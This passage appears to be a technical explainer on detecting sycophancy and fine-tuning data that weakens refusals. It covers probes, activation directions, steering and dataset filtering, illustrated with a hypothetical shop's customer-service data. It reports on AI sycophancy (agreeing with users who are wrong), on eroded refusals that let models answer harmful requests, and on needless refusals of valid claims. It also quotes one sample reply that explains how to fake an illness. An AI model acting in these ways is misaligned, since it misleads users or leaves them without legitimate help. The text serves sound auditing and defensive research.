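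A reviewer who reads 50 dialogues at random can expect about five that call for resistance, and will get two or fewer about one time in ten. Suppose the sample from Set B contains five and the assistant goes along in all of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then 48% to 100%. In a typical sample from Set A, the assistant would go along in one case out of five, which gives an interval of about 1% to 72%. The two intervals overlap, so the reviewer couldn't be sure which dataset was worse. If the reviewer instead drew all 50 dialogues from the 100 that call for resistance, the estimate for Set A would usually be within about eight percentage points of the true rate.

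Checking every example doesn't solve the problem either. A content filter would pass most of Set B because advice about a dishwasher setting contains nothing prohibited. Even a filter that deleted every reply in which the assistant wrongly went along would leave Set B with only five corrections or refusals among 905 dialogues (0.6%), compared with 80 among 980 (8%) in Set A. Every remaining reply in Set B would be correct, but the dataset would still barely train the model to resist. To fix that, the developer would have to add corrections and refusals.

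### Why detectors confuse agreement with sycophancy

Many sycophancy detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe can easily learn to detect agreement instead of sycophancy, because a sycophantic reply may use the same words as an honest reply to a user who is right. To tell them apart, the probe has to take into account both the reply and whether the user's claim is true.

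Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using dialogues in which a professor states a belief and asks what the assistant believes. For example, if the professor says Bishkek is in Germany, the sycophantic reply agrees, while the candid reply says it is in Kyrgyzstan. In 29% of the candid examples, the professor was right and the assistant agreed, so a probe that only detected agreement would mislabel those examples as sycophantic.

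The best probe's AUC, its chance of ranking a sycophantic reply above a candid one, was 0.976 on the subjects it had trained on, which included cities and translations, and 0.879 on arithmetic. These scores look high, but a detector that noticed only whether the reply echoed the user would also do well. It would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie with the 29% that agree. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be

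$$0.71\times 1+0.29\times 0.5=0.855$$

If the arithmetic examples have the same mixture, the probe did little better on them than this crude detector. The same calculation is more encouraging for the familiar subjects. To reach 0.976 overall, the probe would need an AUC of at least about 0.92 between sycophantic and honest agreement, even if it ranked every disagreement correctly. The equivalent minimum for arithmetic is only 0.58. Bajwa and Poesio did not directly measure how well the probe separates the two kinds of agreement, and they acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect the echo.

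A detector that works for false facts may also fail for opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied the two separately in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their factual dialogues, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user pushes back. The assistant is sycophantic if it then accepts the claim. In the opinion dialogues, the assistant starts neutral and is sycophantic if it adopts the user's opinion as its own. The table gives the AUC of probes trained on one kind of dialogue or on a mixture.

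| Model | Training dialogues | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In Llama, a probe trained on facts was only slightly better than chance on opinions. Training on facts and opinions together solved the problem in both models, so a screener should include both.

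GPT-5 labelled these dialogues. One person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with GPT-5 on 88, so some of the probes' apparent successes and errors may be due to wrong labels. The dialogues also contain no users who push back and turn out to be right. A probe trained on them might wrongly flag a Larkfield reply that begins "You're right, we charged you twice" when the shop did charge the customer twice.

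Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a similar split among five public sycophancy datasets. With a small Llama model, the datasets fell into two groups, and probes worked well within a group but poorly across groups. Each test set had only 22 to 40 examples, so the pattern is more reliable than any single score.

A stricter test keeps the agreement constant. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built one from pairs of short factual statements, such as which branch of the American military a person served in. In each pair, the user states a true or a false version and the assistant agrees in the same words. A detector that relied on the assistant echoing the user would score 0.5 on these pairs. Wu and Wei built their own data partly because the wording alone reveals the label in many public safety datasets.

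Detecting false agreement also requires knowledge of the facts. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true from false on the same kind of statements without the conversation. Even with a million labelled examples, the probes reached an AUC of only 0.82 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.944 on one with 72 billion. A small screening model may miss a sycophantic reply because it lacks the facts that show the user is wrong. A model of any size can't check a reply about Larkfield's return policy unless someone supplies the policy.

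### Auditing the whole dataset

To measure conditional compliance, an auditor first reviews the prompts with the replies hidden, because a confident reply can make a bad request look reasonable. Searching the replies for words such as "unfortunately" would find mainly the cases in which the assistant resisted. Larkfield might look for prompts that involve unsafe uses of a product, false beliefs about care or warranties, requests that break store policy, ambiguous orders, or claims to special authority. A language-model judge could do the first pass if given the product manuals and the return policy.

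Recording the harm each possible mistake could do also helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label both the harm of agreeing with a user who is wrong and the harm of challenging one who is right. For the kettle cord under the rug, wrongly agreeing could cause a fire, while an unnecessary warning would take the customer a few seconds to read. They also label how open the user seems to disagreement. On their test messages, the average rate of inappropriate agreement across the 14 models was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. An audit that leaves out insistent customers could therefore miss the cases where an assistant is most likely to agree inappropriately.

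The auditor then reads or grades the replies to the selected prompts and calculates the conditional compliance rate for each kind of situation, because a single average could hide a serious weakness. If all 20 failures in Set A concerned electrical safety, for example, the overall rate of 20% would understate the problem in that area. The auditor should also check a sample of ordinary requests for needless refusals and corrections. If the dataset contains no situations that call for resistance, the rate is undefined. This should not count as a pass, because the model would have no examples from which to learn when to resist.

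Automated grading also introduces errors. Three of the Meta researchers labelled 299 replies, discussed their disagreements and took the majority verdict. Their grader matched that verdict on 275 replies, or 92%. The other 24 were replies that the grader flagged but the majority considered acceptable. If the grader flagged acceptable replies in Set A at the same rate, it would flag about 11 of the 80 along with the 20 failures, so the measured failure rate would be 31% instead of 20%. The rate for Set B would barely change, because only five of its replies are acceptable.

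The measured rate of inappropriate agreement depends on the grader. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three models grade the same 28,402 responses, one found inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of them and another found it in 30.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders beyond chance and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.39 and 0.52 for each pair. An auditor comparing two datasets should therefore use the same grader for both, and have people check some of its verdicts before relying on any single rate.

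Matched prompts provide another test. The auditor writes two versions of a question that differ only in what the user claims to believe:

- "Can this cast-iron pan go in the dishwasher?"
- "I'm sure this cast-iron pan can go in the dishwasher. Can it?"

The care instructions are the same in both cases, so the advice should be too. The share of pairs in which the advice changes shows how much the user's belief influences the answer. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) similarly defines sycophancy as a model shifting toward the user's stated belief even against the evidence. A change in tone alone doesn't count, and the test can't catch an assistant that gives the same wrong advice both times.

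Matched prompts are easiest to use with synthetic data, because the shop can send both versions to the teacher model. A customer-service log usually contains only one version of each question, so the auditor has to find customers who asked about the same thing but held different beliefs. Counting how often customers are right is useful even when every reply is correct. If they are right 95% of the time, a model could match the training replies almost perfectly by learning to agree.

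### What an audit of preference data found

If people prefer agreeable replies even when the user is wrong, training on highly rated conversations will add obedience bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three public datasets in which people chose between responses. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses.

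The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the almost 42,000 in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice into pairs and graded every response on the 0-to-6 scale. For each dataset, they then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns of the table give the same type of difference for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback.

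| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement | Gap in inappropriate pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable response, but the two responses were often equally agreeable. The gap in inappropriate agreement never exceeded 2.3 percentage points. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, so part of the preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of needless contradiction. When two other models graded the pairs, the overall gap remained positive in all three datasets.

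The averages hide larger differences. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well, because its gap for valid factual claims was smaller, at +14.2 points. The researchers report any group with more than 100 comparisons, so a gap of a few points in the smallest groups could be due to chance.

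The gap also seemed to depend on the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was +21.8 points when users seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 when they seemed open to it. For invalid claims from users who seemed open, it was −3.5, so those users slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, so the audit doesn't show how much sycophancy the data would cause. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. They recommend auditing each combination of claim validity, user openness and subject, then adjusting how much weight each one gets in training. At Larkfield, that would mean comparing the ratings of candid and compliant replies to customers who were wrong, and keeping good corrections in the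 training data even when they received only one star.

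## How can activations measure a push toward compliance or agreement?

Auditing a dataset for conditional compliance takes careful reading, so a team with 10,000 conversations needs to decide which to read first. It can use a model's activations to score each reply on a scale from refusal to compliance, or from candour to sycophancy. Activations also take less time and memory to compute than gradients.

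### Building a compliance direction

Zhang and colleagues built their compliance direction from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a compliant response and a refusal. As a formula, the direction at a given layer is

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i,y_i^{\text{comply}})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i,y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

Here *h*(*x*, *y*) is the average activation over response *y* to prompt *x*, and *N* is the number of prompts.

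Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 3) for compliance and (−1, −1) for refusal. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new response with the activation (1, 1) has a position along this direction, called its projection, of 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4. The average refusal is at −1.4 and the average compliant response is at 3.6, so the new response is slightly closer to compliance.

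Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's subject and language largely cancel out. Any other average difference between the two groups remains in the direction. For example, compliant responses are usually longer than refusals and rarely open with an apology, so a new response could get a high projection partly because it is long.

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned model might answer harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and comply anyway. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues built another direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. They then paired both kinds of prompt with both compliant responses and refusals. The prompt direction separated harmful from harmless prompts whether the response complied or refused,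 and the compliance direction separated compliance from refusal for both kinds of prompt. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, so an activation's position along one gives little information about its position along the other.

The researchers next compared the model before and after ordinary fine-tuning, using harmful requests from a test set called DirectHarm4. From the middle layers onward, the activations moved considerably toward compliance but only slightly toward the harmless end of the prompt direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model can still tell the two kinds of request apart, and that its refusals weaken because it has become more compliant.

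This fits what Hawkins and colleagues found in other small models, where changes in the harmful–harmless direction did not track changes in compliance. But separate clusters show only that the activations still contain the distinction, and the model may not use it to produce its answer. The two movements are also hard to compare, because even a slight movement along the harmful–harmless direction could matter if harmful and harmless prompts lie close together on it.

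### Choosing a layer

A model has dozens of layers, and some separate compliance from refusal more clearly than others. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of the variation along the compliance direction that comes from the difference between the two groups:

$$\text{compliance-aware score}=\frac{B}{B+W}$$

*B* adds up the squared distance from each response's group average to the overall average. *W* adds up the squared distance from each response to its own group average. Suppose two compliant responses are at 3 and 5 and two refusals are at −5 and −3. The group averages are 4 and −4, so *B* is 4 × 16 = 64, *W* is 4 and the score is 0.94. At another layer, the compliant responses might be at 1 and 7 and the refusals at −7 and −1. The averages are the same, but the responses within each group are more spread out, so *W* rises to 36 and the score falls to 0.64. The highest-scoring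 layers were layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 in Qwen2.5.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, look for the layer that most affects refusals. Their method, LARF, uses 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time". A model is often on the verge of refusing these, so a small change can tip it either way. The researchers strengthen one layer at a time by multiplying its weights by 1 + α, then weaken it by multiplying them by 1 − α, and count the refusals in each case. With *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ for the two counts, the layer's sensitivity is

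$$k=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c^{+}(\alpha)-c^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

Layer 13 of Llama 3 had the highest sensitivity, at 370. That corresponds to 37 more refusals when its weights were 10% stronger than when they were 10% weaker, or 74 more for a 20% change in each direction. With larger changes, many layers began to behave erratically.

LARF chose layer 13 for Llama 3.1 too, and layer 18 for Qwen2.5, each one layer below DataShield's choice. LARF takes the activation as it leaves the layer, so the difference may come only from how the two teams number layers. This close agreement is reassuring because the two tests are unrelated. The choice of layer matters because the examples that score highest at the chosen layer overlap relatively little with those that score highest at other layers.

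### Scoring a training example

An example teaches a model little if the model would have given the same response anyway. DataShield therefore compares the training response with the model's own response to the same prompt:

$$\text{score}(x)=\big(h(y_{\text{train}})-h(y_{\text{own}})\big)\cdot v$$

Suppose Larkfield's training data contains the customer who wants to run a kettle's cord under the rug, and the reply recommends a grey cord. That reply has a projection of 1.4, while the model's own reply, which warns about fire, has a projection of 0.5. The score is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so training on this example would push the model toward compliance. For a customer who wants a replacement lid, the projections might be 1.4 for the training reply and 1.3 for the model's own. The score is then only 0.1, because the model already grants such requests. A training reply more cautious than the model's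 own gets a negative score.

The kettle example assumes that a direction built from plainly harmful requests also detects agreement that is polite but risky. A shop would have to test that assumption on its own data.

Generating a new response to every prompt would take a long time, so DataShield replaces the activation of the model's own response with the activation at the last token of the prompt, which the model computes anyway. This assumes that the last-token activation already reflects how the model is about to respond. A constant error in the substitute won't change the ranking, but an error that varies with the subject of the prompt will make some subjects rank too high.

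With the shortcut, scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples on one graphics processor took half an hour. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.5 hours for He and colleagues' gradient method and ten minutes for LARF.

LARF doesn't compare a response with the model's own. Its reference set contains 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories, and pairs every instruction with a harmful answer and a refusal. The method averages the activations at the end of the harmful answers to get *r*_unsafe and at the end of the refusals to get *r*_safe. An example with activation *r* gets the score

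$$\text{score}=\cos(r,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,r_{\text{safe}})$$

The cosine measures how closely two activations point the same way, regardless of their length. If an example has a similarity of 0.62 to the unsafe average and 0.55 to the safe one, its score is 0.07. After scaling every activation to length 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{score}=r\cdot(r_{\text{unsafe}}-r_{\text{safe}})$$

so LARF also measures a position along a line from refusal to compliance. What it lacks is DataShield's correction for what the model would have said anyway. LARF might therefore give the two Larkfield replies the same score.

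Subtracting the safe average is important, because when Li and colleagues ranked examples by similarity to the unsafe answers alone, the ranking became worse at both ends. He and colleagues had found the same with gradients. LARF takes its activation after the whole response, so it can pick up harmful text near the end, unlike He and colleagues' ten-token gradient method.

### What a correlation above 0.9 shows

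To check the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues collected harmful and harmless prompts from seven datasets, with responses that accepted or refused them. They asked GPT-4 to rate each response for compliance from 0 to 100, and averaged the ratings and the DataShield scores for each group of responses. Across the groups, the two averages correlated above 0.9 in all three models.

A correlation this high is easy to get when half the groups accept and half refuse. Let *d* be the distance between the two halves and *s* the standard deviation within each half, and suppose both are the same for the scores and the ratings. If scores and ratings had no relationship at all within either half, the overall correlation would still be

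$$r=\frac{(d/2)^2}{(d/2)^2+s^2}$$

If *d* is six times *s*, this gives 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The halves were probably far apart, because the responses for Alpaca and Dolly were stock phrases that a simple search could separate, such as "Sure! Allow me to" and "I cannot comply with that".

The result therefore shows that the score distinguishes acceptance from refusal. A screener has the harder task of ranking thousands of ordinary helpful answers, nearly all of which would count as acceptances. The test also compared the shortcut with GPT-4's ratings rather than with scores based on the model's own responses, so it is only indirect evidence that the shortcut is a good substitute for those scores. GPT-4 rated how fully each response followed the user's instructions and formatting requirements, which is different from willingness to help with something harmful.

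Training tests give better evidence that the ranking identifies examples that make a model less safe. Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 63.75% on DirectHarm4 after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest DataShield scores, compared with 36.75% after training on random examples.

### What high-scoring examples look like

Dolly labels each example by type of task. Among the 1,000 examples with the highest DataShield scores, brainstorming and open-ended questions were much more common than among the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest-scoring examples mostly involved classifying, extracting information from a passage and answering questions about a supplied text. The pattern was the same in all three models. High-scoring responses were also longer.

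In one high-scoring example, the user asks for views on parenting and gets a long, emotional reflection. In another, the user asks how to fake an illness to skip school, and the assistant explains how to heat a thermometer on a light bulb. A third contains a garbled passage that seems to belong to a different task, followed by quick ways to lose all your money. The parenting answer is harmless, but the school answer is mild misconduct that a content judge with suitable criteria could have caught. In one low-scoring example, the user asks whether cats have wings, and the assistant answers in two short sentences.

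Li and colleagues found a similar preference for long answers and for answers set out point by point. The table compares the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples for each model with the full dataset.

| Examples | Point-by-point answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 27.6% | 138 |
| Highest-scoring, Llama 3 | 51.6% | 354 |
| Highest-scoring, Llama 3.1 | 87.2% | 349 |
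| Highest-scoring, Qwen2.5 | 55.8% | 333 |

Length was the more consistent feature. In PubMedQA, a medical dataset with almost no point-by-point answers, Llama 3's highest-scoring responses averaged 93 tokens, compared with 54 for the whole dataset. In Magicoder, a programming dataset, Qwen2.5's highest-scoring examples used points only slightly more often than average (28.8% compared with 25.9%), but they were still longer than average.

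Li and colleagues suggest that models refuse in short replies, so training on long, structured answers disrupts that pattern. But the high scores could also come from the measurement itself. If the refusals in the reference set are short and the harmful answers are long, the direction between them partly represents length, and any long answer will score higher. Comparing high- and low-scoring examples of equal length would help to distinguish the two explanations.

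Deleting the highest-ranked replies could change what the assistant is good at. Larkfield's longest and most open-ended replies might be its advice on choosing a first set of pans. Without that advice, the training data would consist mainly of order numbers and delivery dates.

### When sycophancy appears in training

A model can comply with requests without flattering anyone, so sycophancy needs a separate direction. Researchers also disagree about which training data to examine for it. After pretraining, developers usually apply instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning like Larkfield's, and then preference training on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Many researchers consider preference training the main cause of sycophancy, because people often favour agreeable answers. If they are right, a screener who checks only the supervised data will miss the main cause.

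Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this view on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The developers of these open models released a copy after each training stage and most of the training data, so the researchers could see when sycophancy increased. They used three tests:

- The pushback test starts from a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The user objects and proposes a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is how often the model gives up its correct answer.
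- In the opinion test, the user describes their background and views and asks a question related to them. The score is how often the model takes the user's side, and 50% is neutral.
- The social test uses requests for advice, including posts by people whom an online community judged to be in the wrong. The score combines how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts a doubtful premise.

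| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
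| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, every score had reached at least 92% of its value after preference training. The change in social behaviour was especially large. OLMo 3 emotionally validated the user in 47% of its coherent answers to advice questions after pretraining and in 84% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 19% for human respondents.

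Some of the increases happened in stages other than supervised fine-tuning. SmolLM3's opinion score had already reached 96.1% in an additional stage before supervised fine-tuning, and OLMo 3's rose most in the final stage, when its developers rewarded answers that a program could check. The pretrained models abandoned correct answers most often, and the supervised versions did so less.

These results count against preference training as the main cause of sycophancy in these three models. They are weaker evidence about how it would affect a less sycophantic model, because it always came after supervised fine-tuning. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Yang and colleagues also point out that other developers' preference-trained models wrote much of the supervised data. Human preferences could therefore still be an earlier source of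 the sycophancy.

Supervised examples can make a model highly sycophantic, which matters more to a screener than where sycophancy originates. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is compatible with this, since it found only small differences in inappropriate agreement between preferred and rejected responses.

### Building and testing a sycophancy direction

To look for the data responsible, Yang and colleagues built a sycophancy direction for each final model. They used 450 questions in which a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks the model to choose option A or B. One option agrees with the user. The researchers gave the model the same question with each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the letter. The direction is the average difference:

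$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(p_i,c_i^{+})-a(p_i,c_i^{-})\big]$$

Here *p* is the question, *c*⁺ is the letter of the answer that agrees with the user, and *c*⁻ is the other letter. Option A was the sycophantic choice in exactly half the questions, so that the direction would not reflect a preference for one letter.

This is a cleaner comparison than DataShield's because the paired texts differ by only one letter, so their length and tone match. But it covers only one form of sycophancy. A direction from a separate set of questions was very similar (cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96), but those questions also consisted of a personal description and an opinion. Baez and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on opinions did much worse on false facts. Tülu 3 starts from the same pretrained model, so its direction could have the same weakness.

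Separating two groups of activations doesn't show that a direction influences what a model writes. To test this, the researchers steered each model by adding the direction to its activations as it processed the text:

$$a \leftarrow a+\alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here *v* has length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the original activations along the direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic, and a negative α should make it less so. The steered models received 20 prompts from users with bad ideas, such as proposing marriage during a best friend's wedding vows. GPT-4.1 mini rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

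| Model | Steered away from sycophancy (α = −3) | Not steered | Steered toward sycophancy (α = +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Steering toward sycophancy worked well in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and the replies stayed coherent. In OLMo 3, it had no detectable effect at one layer (an increase of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 3.4), but the increase was 7.2 points at a different layer. Steering OLMo 3 away from sycophancy worked, with a drop of 11 points. As a control, the researchers tried random directions of the same size at one layer of each model. A single random direction changed the average rating by up to 7 points, but the average change over three random directions was at most 4 points in any model.

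Steering worked less well on multiple-choice questions. Without steering, SmolLM3 gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 83%. Steering away from sycophancy lowered this to 57%, but steering toward it also lowered it, to 65%. Many of the questions offered the choices "Agree" and "Disagree", and strong steering made the model favour "Agree" even when a sycophantic model would have chosen "Disagree" to match the user's views. The direction therefore seems partly to represent agreement in general. This problem can't be detected with the 20 written prompts because they all ask for agreement with something foolish, so any agreement counts as sycophancy.

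### Which datasets score highest

Yang and colleagues then scored samples of up to 400 examples from each fine-tuning and preference dataset. An example's score is its average activation over the assistant's replies, minus the average μ for all the sampled training data, projected onto the sycophancy direction:

$$s(x)=(\bar a(x)-\mu)\cdot v$$

A score of zero is average for that model's training data. The size of the scores can't be compared between models.

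| Model | Four highest-scoring datasets, all supervised | Highest-scoring preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Summaries (0.092), OpenHermes 2.5 (0.068), rewriting (0.063), questions about tables (0.060) | 0.047 |
| OLMo 3 | Persona-based school mathematics (0.168), persona-based Python (0.164), OpenMathInstruct 2 (0.137), FLAN (0.122) | 0.070 |
| Tülu 3 | Persona-based school mathematics (0.072), OpenMathInstruct 2 (0.069), persona-based code (0.047), CoCoNot (0.045) | 0.024 |

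The averages for whole stages were closer. Supervised and preference data both averaged 0.025 in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, at 0.066 compared with 0.052, and lower in Tülu 3, at 0.001 compared with 0.014. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, counting repeated passes, so the researchers conclude that it exposes a model to more sycophantic material overall.

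That conclusion holds only if the scores measure sycophancy, and the list of datasets is a reason to doubt that they do. Most of the top datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contain mathematics or code. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is about a man who weighs his cattle to check a news report. In an example from Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset, the assistant calculates the cost of a father's trip to the pool with his three children, and there is no mistaken belief for it to endorse. CoCoNot's place on the list is even more surprising, because that dataset is meant to teach models when not to comply.

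Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones are drier. In a typical example from SmolLM3's top dataset, the assistant summarises an email by writing that Michael "is pleased with the progress and agrees" to regular meetings. Here the assistant is reporting Michael's agreement rather than agreeing with the user. Very short answers can also get extreme scores, which affects datasets such as OpenHermes and FLAN.

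The ranking can also change with the model used to calculate it. The researchers scored the datasets again with the pretrained models and compared the resulting order with the one from the final models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91 for OLMo 3, 0.66 for SmolLM3 and only 0.18 for Tülu 3. OLMo 3 had the most stable ranking but responded least to steering toward sycophancy, so stability alone doesn't show that a ranking measures the right thing.

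Comparing average scores may also understate the effect of preference data. Preference training teaches a model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, rather than to imitate a single response as in supervised fine-tuning, so its effect depends on the difference between their scores. Chosen responses scored higher on average in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025. On a separate set of human-written replies from Reddit, SmolLM3's average scores were −0.114 for chosen replies and −0.120 for rejected ones. Although both are far below average, preference training on these pairs would push the model slightly toward whatever the direction measures.

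Supervised data needs a similar correction. A cheerfully answered word problem may score high but teach the model nothing new about agreement if the model would have answered just as cheerfully. Subtracting the model's own response, as DataShield does, could remove some of this effect. A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the highest-scoring dataset and compare how sycophantic the two versions are. Yang and colleagues worked with released models, so their scores measure how closely data resembles sycophancy along one direction, not whether the data caused it.

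Before using such a direction on its own conversations, Larkfield could test it on 50 pairs of customer messages about returns and product care. Each pair would have one correct message and one mistaken message, both followed by the same agreeable reply. If the replies to mistaken customers consistently score higher, the direction detects something more than agreement, and the shop can use the scores to decide which conversations to read first. If the scores are about the same, ranking by score would mostly bring up friendly replies, and reviewers' time would be better spent on conversations selected because the customer was wrong.

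## How much safety does filtering preserve, and at what cost?

A high score is only a prediction that an example will weaken a model's refusals. To find out whether removing high-scoring examples helps, researchers have to train a model on the remaining data and compare its attack success rate with those of three other models: the original, one trained on the whole dataset, and one trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered dataset.

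If *B* is the rate for the original model, *U* the rate after training on the unfiltered data and *F* the rate after training on the filtered data, then

$$\text{share of damage prevented}=\frac{U-F}{U-B}$$

Suppose training on all the data raises the rate of harmful responses from 10% to 60%, and training on the filtered data raises it only to 30%. Filtering has then prevented 30 points of the 50-point increase, or 60% of it. Training on a random selection of the same size shows how much of this benefit comes from using fewer examples. Most of the evidence comes from four studies, and none reports all four rates (before training, and after training on the full, filtered, and randomly selected data).

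### Ordinary instruction data

Zhang and colleagues tested filtering on 10,000 random examples from Alpaca. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the top 20%, and trained on the remaining 8,000. The methods were DataShield and LARF, which use activations, as well as SEAL, GradSafe, and the gradient method of He and colleagues. GradSafe also uses gradients, but it ignores the training response and scores each prompt as if the answer were "Sure". The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

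| Training data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.75% | 11.00% | 9.50% |
| All 10,000 examples | 23.75% | 61.75% | 61.75% |
| Filtered with GradSafe | 17.75% | 58.25% | 59.75% |
| Filtered with He and colleagues' method | 17.75% | 52.00% | 60.25% |
| Filtered with SEAL | 16.25% | 42.50% | 43.75% |
| Filtered with LARF | 15.00% | 39.50% | 34.75% |
| Filtered with DataShield | 14.25% | 32.50% | 26.75% |

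DataShield did best for all three models. It prevented 67% of the damage in Qwen2.5, 58% in Llama 3.1 and 86% in Llama 3, where there was much less damage to prevent. Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on the filtered data still answered almost three times as many harmful requests as the original model.

These shares depend on the test. DirectHarm4 is deliberately hard, because it uses four categories of request that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. On two broader sets of requests, DataShield prevented more of the damage in Qwen2.5, with 87% on HarmBench and 99% on HEx-PHI.

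The experiment didn't test random removal, but another result from the same study allows a rough estimate of its effect. Training Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 random Alpaca examples produced a rate of 26.25%. If the rate rose steadily between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, removing 2,000 at random would lower it by about 8 points, compared with 35 for DataShield. The estimate for Llama 3.1 is the same. Llama 3 doesn't fit this assumption, since 1,000 random examples did more damage (36.75%) than all 10,000. For Qwen2.5, at least, 8,000 filtered examples were about as damaging as 1,000 random ones, so filtering allowed eight times as much training for the same loss of safety.

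Filtering prevented less of the damage from Dolly. Training on 10,000 Dolly examples raised Llama 3.1's rate from 11.00% to 80.50%, and DataShield held it to 47.00%, preventing 48% of the damage. The Dolly results for the other two models seem to contain copying errors. GradSafe's figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are identical to two decimal places on all three tests, and the figures for Llama 3 with He and colleagues' filter match those for Qwen2.5 with no filter, so those rows can't be used to compare the methods. Zhang and colleagues give no capability scores for the filtered models, so their study doesn't show whether filtering made the models less useful.

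### A dataset of almost a million examples

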